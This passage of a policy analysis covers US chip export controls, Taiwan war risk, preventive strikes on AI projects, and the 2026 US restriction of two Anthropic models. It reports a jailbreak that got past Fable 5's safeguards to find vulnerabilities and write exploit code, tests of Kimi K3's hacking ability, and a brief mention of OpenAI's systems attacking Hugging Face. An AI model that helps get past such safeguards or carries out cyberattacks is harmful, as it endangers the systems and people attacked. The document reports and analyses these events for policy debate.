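| May 2024 | Inauguration of President Lai Ching-te | Seven months after the October 2023 rule |
| October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | Two months before the memory and tool controls |
| December 2024 (unannounced naval deployment) | Lai's stops in Hawaii and Guam | A week after the memory and tool controls |
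| April 2025 | Lai called China a "foreign hostile force" | Shortly before the H20 licence requirement |
| December 2025 | An American arms package of about $11 billion | Three weeks after Trump opened H200 sales |

Only the December 2024 deployment came soon after a major control, and Lai's trip explains it at least as well. The December 2025 drills, the largest to that date according to *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager, 2026), took place while the United States was loosening its controls. Beijing presented them as a warning against "external interference". Messingschlager attributes them to Trump making American commitments look negotiable, which invites China to test them with pressure short of war. If he is right, trading chip controls for economic concessions could be more dangerous than keeping the controls, because it would add to that impression.

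China's nuclear expansion began too early for the broad chip rule of October 2022 to have caused it. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found about 300 missile silos under construction in northern and western China. The US Defense Department estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. The official defence budget grew by 7.1 percent in 2022 and by 7.2 percent in each of the next three years, so it did not jump after the rule. However, the official budget leaves out some military spending, and money could have shifted towards chips or preparations for Taiwan without changing the total.

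The evidence of provocation would be stronger if Chinese leaders or officers cited lost chips as a reason to fight, as Japan's leaders cited oil. A Chinese economist called in 2022 for seizing Taiwan's chip plants, but she did not speak for the armed forces. The reasons a government gives in public may also differ from those its leaders discuss in private. Historians know what Nagano and Tojo said about oil because Japan lost the war and its records became available. No comparable records of Xi's discussions are available.

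China has also used export controls instead of force in a dispute over Taiwan. In late 2025, Japan's prime minister suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China restricted dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, and its shipments of rare earths to Japan fell by 78 percent in the first two months, according to CSIS.

### What four years without a war can show

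China has not attacked Taiwan since the broad chip rule, but this is weak evidence that the rule was safe. If, hypothetically, the chance of war were 1 percent a year without the controls and 2 percent with them, the controls would have doubled the danger, but the chance of four peaceful years would have fallen only from 96 to 92 percent. Four years of peace would be strong evidence only against a claim that the controls made war probable.

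Similarly, the timing of the exercises suggests that chip rules did not trigger them. But the rules may still have slowly changed what Chinese leaders expect, and Copeland's theory is about expectations.

### Does the Chinese military have the chips?

American officials justified the 2022 controls by saying that China used advanced chips to build weapons and speed up military decisions. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had already bought American AI chips by then. Georgetown University researchers reported in 2022 that they had found 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them American designs.

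In January 2024 Reuters found public tender documents showing that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had obtained small batches of restricted Nvidia chips after the ban. One army unit in Wuxi sought three A100s and later a single H100. A handful of chips is enough to run a program that recognises ships in satellite images, but training a leading AI model takes thousands.

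Purchase records are a poor guide to what the PLA lacks. The most secret units do not publish tenders, and a laboratory that abandoned a simulation because it lacked chips would leave no purchase record. The PLA also has first claim on scarce supplies, much as the Soviet military did, so it could take chips from civilian companies in an emergency, or use Huawei's. A national shortage would therefore probably hurt Chinese internet companies before it hurt weapons designers, and denying China chips is likely to affect the PLA less than it affects Chinese AI as a whole.

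### Would Taiwan's factories be worth capturing?

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so people disagree about whether American chip controls make an invasion more likely. One argument is that the controls leave China with less to lose from a war. In the earlier worked example, the target held back from war partly because it would lose trade worth 25. If chip controls had already removed 5 of that, the value of fighting would rise from 5 to 10. China still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, along with much else, so the controls have removed only part of what it would lose by fighting.

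*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that an invader would gain little, because Taiwan's factories could not run for long without the rest of the supply chain. TSMC's most advanced lines need American design software, Japanese chemicals, and ASML's machines, which need German lasers and optics. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable ASML's machines remotely.

Pham and Scholten nevertheless think that chip controls weaken this protection. Each restriction gives China another reason to make its own tools, and a China that no longer needed foreign suppliers would lose less by fighting. They want narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They admit that their advice assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected an invasion soon might reasonably prefer to hold back China's technology now.

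Their argument combines two kinds of deterrence that chip controls affect differently. Controls on tools make captured factories less useful, at least until China has its own EUV machines, while controls on chips reduce the trade that China would lose by attacking. Copeland's proposal to withhold the tools but sell the chips would preserve both kinds of deterrence.

Chips may matter less to Beijing than this debate implies. Its claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and Chinese leaders who wanted the island for political reasons might accept the loss of its factories. They might also expect to lose less from a blockade than from an invasion. The factories do affect the United States' stake in Taiwan, which is changing as TSMC builds plants in Arizona. Pham and Scholten warn that a United States able to make its own advanced chips might be less willing to defend Taiwan.

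In *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency*, Shatz, Hafner and colleagues (2025) studied what the United States, Australia, Japan and Britain might do if they expected an attack within three to six months. They conclude that sanctions alone are unlikely to deter China, and that allies would be unlikely to join in early without strong American pressure.

### Oil in 1941 and chips now

The goods that America cut off from China and Japan behave very differently, though people often compare the two cases because both involve a rising Asian power, an American cutoff and an alternative source a short distance across the sea.

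| | Japan and oil, 1941 | China and AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Burned up within about two years | Chips work for years, but stored foreign memory for making more is running out |
| Substitute | Synthetic fuel could not replace imports | Domestic chips are slower and scarce, but output is growing |
| Source to seize | Oil fields in the Dutch East Indies | Factories that need foreign machines, materials and maintenance |
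| Urgency | Fuel, weather and the naval balance all favoured an early attack | Domestic supply improves with time |

The biggest difference between an oil embargo and chip controls is how quickly the target's stock runs out. A navy that uses 5 units of oil a month from a stock of 100 can't leave port after 20 months. If 5 percent of a stock of AI chips failed each year (an assumed rate), about 77 of every 100 would still work after five years. China's ships and missiles also run without advanced AI chips, so a chip cutoff would not leave China unable to fight after a certain date.

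A stock of chips can still lose value relative to a rival's. If China's computing power stayed level while the American total doubled every year, a fivefold American lead would become fortyfold in three years. China would then have a worry more like Japan's about American shipbuilding than Japan's about oil. But China's total is growing, and its navy, unlike Japan's in 1941, has been gaining on the American one. Brian Wong, a Hong Kong scholar quoted in The Business Times, says China's priority is to free itself from American technology within two or three years. Leaders who believe that is possible have a reason to wait, even if the timeline is too optimistic.

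High-bandwidth memory comes closest to the oil case, because Huawei uses up its stockpile of foreign-made memory as it builds chips. But South Korea makes most of that memory, so seizing Taiwan would not replace the lost supply. China clearly meets only one of the five conditions that make a cutoff likely to provoke an attack. It has no acceptable way out, because Washington has not named any concession that would restore full supply. The condition most likely to change is whether advanced chips are vital enough to justify a war, and that depends on what AI turns out to be able to do.

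### Preventive attack in a race for advanced AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed guarding chips like enriched uranium, argue in the same paper that states would sabotage any rival whose AI came close to giving it lasting military dominance. They expect cyberattacks first, then possibly strikes on data centres if the cyberattacks failed. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think it could discourage either side from racing for dominance.

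Whether an attack makes sense depends on how likely the rival is to achieve dominance, how harmful that would be, how much of that harm an attack would prevent, and how much harm the attack would cause. In an invented example, living under a dominant rival would do a state 100 units of harm, an attack would prevent half of that by delaying the rival, and the war that followed would do 30 units of harm. Attacking makes sense only if the state thinks its rival has more than a 60 percent chance of achieving dominance. If the attack would prevent only a quarter of the harm, it never makes sense, because it would prevent just 25 units even if the rival were certain to achieve dominance.

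An attack on AI would probably be relatively ineffective. A developer can copy a model's weights to several sites, so destroying one data centre might delay the developer by only a few months. The main American data centres are also in a nuclear-armed country, so bombing them could cost China far more than 30. Covert sabotage is more plausible than an air strike because it is cheaper and easier to deny, though it could start a wider conflict if the victim traced it.

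Chip controls can both lower and raise the risk of a preventive attack. By keeping China behind, they give the United States less reason to attack Chinese AI projects, but they also make an American breakthrough more likely to come first, which gives China more to fear. Japan's planners could measure their oil supply, but nobody can calculate when an AI system would bring dominance, or whether one ever will. A government could therefore attack too early out of fear, or see no reason to attack until it was too late. The half-year gap between the best Chinese and American models makes a strike less likely for now, because neither side is likely to see such a small lead as permanent.

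## Can AI models and their weights be restricted in stages?

A government can restrict a hosted AI model in steps, because the developer runs the model on its own computers and can cut off any user. The government has much less control once someone else holds a copy of the weights. In June 2026 the United States used export control law to restrict two hosted models from Anthropic, an American AI company, and lifted the restriction 18 days later. Most of the foreign customers who lost access were in friendly countries.

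### A file, a service and a publication

A developer can keep a model's weights private and share them only with chosen partners. It can also sell access over the internet, so that customers can use the model without getting the weights. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download.

| What the state restricts | What the user already has | Can a later ban undo the release? |
|---|---|---|
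| Transfer of a closed weights file | A copy that runs without the developer | Only if every holder deletes it |
| Access to a hosted model | Answers to past requests | Yes, within hours, though the answers remain |
| Publication of open weights | A copy that anyone can copy again | No, but it can stop the next version |

The American rule of January 2025 that would have rationed chips worldwide also contained the first control on model weights. BIS applied it to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give the threshold as 10^26 training operations. The rule exempted models with published weights. Licensing files that anyone could already download would have achieved little, but the exemption let a developer escape the control by publishing its model, which cannot be reversed.

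The rule also covered some Chinese companies that trained models on rented American computers. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, it presumed that certain cloud services would result in an unlicensed export of the finished model. BIS never enforced these provisions, and its removal of the weights control in November 2026 left the United States with no control written specifically for weights.

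### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests such as help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Using it, they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

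On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, and some of Anthropic's own staff.

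A sender can restrict a service in stages only if the provider can tell its customers apart. The restriction on Anthropic's two models was formally only a licence requirement, the mildest step of a staged control. It worked as an embargo because Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Even a check that caught 99 percent of foreign users would have left the company exposed to the criminal penalties threatened in the letter. If it had 100 million foreign users (an assumed figure), a million would still have had unlicensed access.

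The first easing came on 26 June. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that more than a hundred companies and some government agencies regained access. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials knew who would be using it, while Fable stayed blocked for the public.

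The Commerce Department lifted both restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's post on X, which said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic first agreed to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, notify it quickly of serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and compute for joint testing. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often than before.

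The control produced a concession from the American seller rather than from a foreign state. Like ZTE, Anthropic had a specific complaint to settle. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether a rival would make concessions.

The government kept some influence over releases after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over when its other partners, including foreign ones, could use Mythos 5. On 26 June another American developer had said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. That developer was evidently OpenAI, since Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the administration extended restrictions to its GPT-5.6. A government can therefore stage a release informally, without a licence rule.

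### What was the danger?

The letter's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not describe the jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

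Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night. It said a narrow jailbreak had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that recalling models on this basis would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, since no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

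Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, blocking Fable did not deny foreign attackers any of the capabilities revealed in the Amazon report. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while it was trying to get Fable back on sale, and Fable might have had dangers that the report did not reveal.

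There were also political reasons to be suspicious of the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. The later restriction on OpenAI's models makes it less likely that a grudge fully explains the order.

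Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, sees two possible tests behind the dispute. Under the first, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something it couldn't do with other available tools. Under the second, they restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if other tools already offer it. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second test, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. That argument is much stronger for a weights file than for a hosted model, because officials who wait for better evidence can still withdraw a hosted model, although they can't undo an attack it has already helped with.

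### Is an answer an export?

American export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights probably qualifies as a release, but it is much less clear that having the model answer the engineer's question does. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. BIS had also told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export.

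The government's best reply is that foreign users can copy a model from its answers through distillation. Harvard Law Review considers this weak because a skilled engineer can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules exclude finished programs from this type of export. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. That would more easily justify blocking certain answers than blocking every foreign user.

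The order was also unusual because it covered the whole world, while the military intelligence provision that Lutnick cited applies to named countries. On 23 June a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The remote access bill that the House passed in January also suggests that many members thought the government lacked the power. The bill had still not cleared the Senate in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

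Despite these doubts, Anthropic complied within hours and the models went offline. A customer deciding whether to rely on an American model has to consider what officials can do in practice as well as what a court might later allow.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The nearest precedent for controlling a file is the American attempt to restrict encryption software. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could readily export mass-market software only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key, which American customers could buy, has more than a trillion trillion times as many. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days with a network of ordinary workstations.

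Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Its supporters later printed the source code as books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back in. Two programmers in Australia wrote a free encryption library that became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the internet still uses.

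Foreign companies also sold strong encryption that American companies could not export. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. Many came from allied countries such as Britain and Germany. The count doesn't measure sales, and some of these products would have existed without the controls, but foreign buyers did not depend on American suppliers.

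The government loosened the rules in steps. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Two years later, they could export them in most cases without that promise. In 2000, the government allowed retail products of any strength to go to most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the controls' failure to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. Online commerce also needed better security than 40-bit encryption could provide, and an appeals court ruled against the rules in 1999, though it later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case.

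The controls may still have given intelligence agencies several years in which many foreign users had weak encryption. They also left a security flaw that researchers found in 2015. Attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys, 15 years after companies last had a legal reason to support them.

A model's weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, but much harder to use. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a newer model than the one in Anthropic's tests, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each (an assumed format), the file would fit on a few hard drives, but just loading it into memory would take 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Chip controls can therefore still hinder a rival that has the file, but they don't stop a bank in Frankfurt from running the model, because the bank can rent the chips.

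### How good is the open alternative?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Fable's return, and published the weights later. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies measured its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in Google Chrome into working attacks. It scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier. But it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target machine. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

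The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest models finished it six and seven times.

A success rate of one in ten can still be useful to an attacker, who can keep trying. If the true rate is 10 percent, 20 attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as two attempts with a model that succeeds 65 percent of the time. However, ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, which could plausibly be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, who might notice repeated attempts, and more attempts may not help with the kind of exploit that Kimi K3 never managed.

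The comparison exaggerates the practical gap in one respect, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards. An ordinary Fable customer would have met refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a foreign user who moves to it from a hosted American model may lose some ability but also escapes supervision, which is a bad result for officials worried about cyberattacks.

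Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that other tests by the UK institute suggest open models moved closer to closed ones on cyber tasks during the year, though Clark co-founded Anthropic and has a commercial interest in the comparison. For many defensive jobs, such as sorting security logs or reviewing code, an open model may already be good enough. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's systems in July.

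### Copying, stealing and building

Distillation is the sender's best reason to restrict hosted access. If it halves Chinese developers' lag, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a block that ended it completely would double the lag. A real block would achieve less, because developers would keep the answers they had already collected and could go on using false accounts or intermediaries. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

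Theft becomes more attractive as legal access gets harder. A Soviet engineer with a stolen blueprint still had to learn to build the machine, whereas a thief with a weights file and enough compute can run the model at once. One theft could defeat a control on closed weights, even if every partner kept to its licence. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. The developer can make theft harder by improving its security, but if the government bars foreign staff from the weights, it may exclude some of the engineers who would do that work.

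Few states can replace an American model with one of their own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind leading models. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. The European Union plans several clusters of that size, but it will have to import the chips. About 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

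Running someone else's open model domestically is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national service for government and essential infrastructure at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also halves about every eight months, so after two years a country could match today's model with an eighth of the compute, though the best models would have improved by then. A cutoff is therefore likely to speed up the growth of a country's capacity to run and adapt models much more than its capacity to train the best ones. Most of these programmes began before June 2026, so the shutdown did not cause them.

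### Allies lost the most

Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in September 2025, so the rivals that worried Lutnick already had little lawful access. Businesses and governments in allied countries still had access, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that they lost it without warning and usually without a contractual remedy. An article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the order hurt the network defenders the models were supposed to help. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

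Competitors quickly used the shutdown in their marketing. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, a day after the letter, and promoted it as a model without borders. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of export control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these as responses to Washington, but training a large model takes longer than a day, so the shutdown can have affected only the timing and marketing. They also report that Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among its most-used models in 2026. That rise began long before June, and low prices probably explain much of it.

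Customers can prepare for another shutdown at little cost. Suppose that keeping an open model ready as a backup costs 2 percent of the loss from a cutoff, compared with 30 percent for the domestic plant in the earlier example. The backup is then worth paying for once the customer's confidence in future access falls below 98 percent, or below 96 percent if the open model would recover only half the loss. An 18-day shutdown could easily reduce confidence by that much. The customer may keep buying the American model for daily use, which limits the harm to American sales, but having a backup weakens the next threat to cut it off.

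Allies have duplicated American technology before. Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, which deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Open-weight models are a much cheaper backup, but governments can put pressure on their use too. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying on the other side. Washington could stop American firms from hosting Kimi K3 and press its allies to do the same, but it could not delete the existing copies.

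Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing new models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese targets. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, along with the computers to run them. Those copies would keep working after a ban, but would fall further behind with each new model the developers withheld.
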